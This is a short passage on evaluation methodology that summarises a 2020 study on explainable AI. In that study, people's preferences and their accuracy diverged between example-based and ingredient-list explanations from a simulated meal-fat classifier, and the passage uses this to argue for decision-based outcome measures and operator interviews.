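Satisfaction ratings can favour the worse programme. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 65 participants judged whether meals contained more than a certain share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on a quarter of them. For half the meals, they saw pictures of meals the AI had classed as similar. For the other half, they saw a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Most preferred and trusted the list. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the list.

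The researchers also asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. They preferred the pictures but predicted equally well with either explanation (64% correct). Testing only predictions would have missed the difference the explanations made to people's own decisions. The trial's main outcome should therefore be whether operators accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones.

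Even a good outcome measure can change what operators do. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the pictures, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. This is another reason to interview operators after the scored cases.
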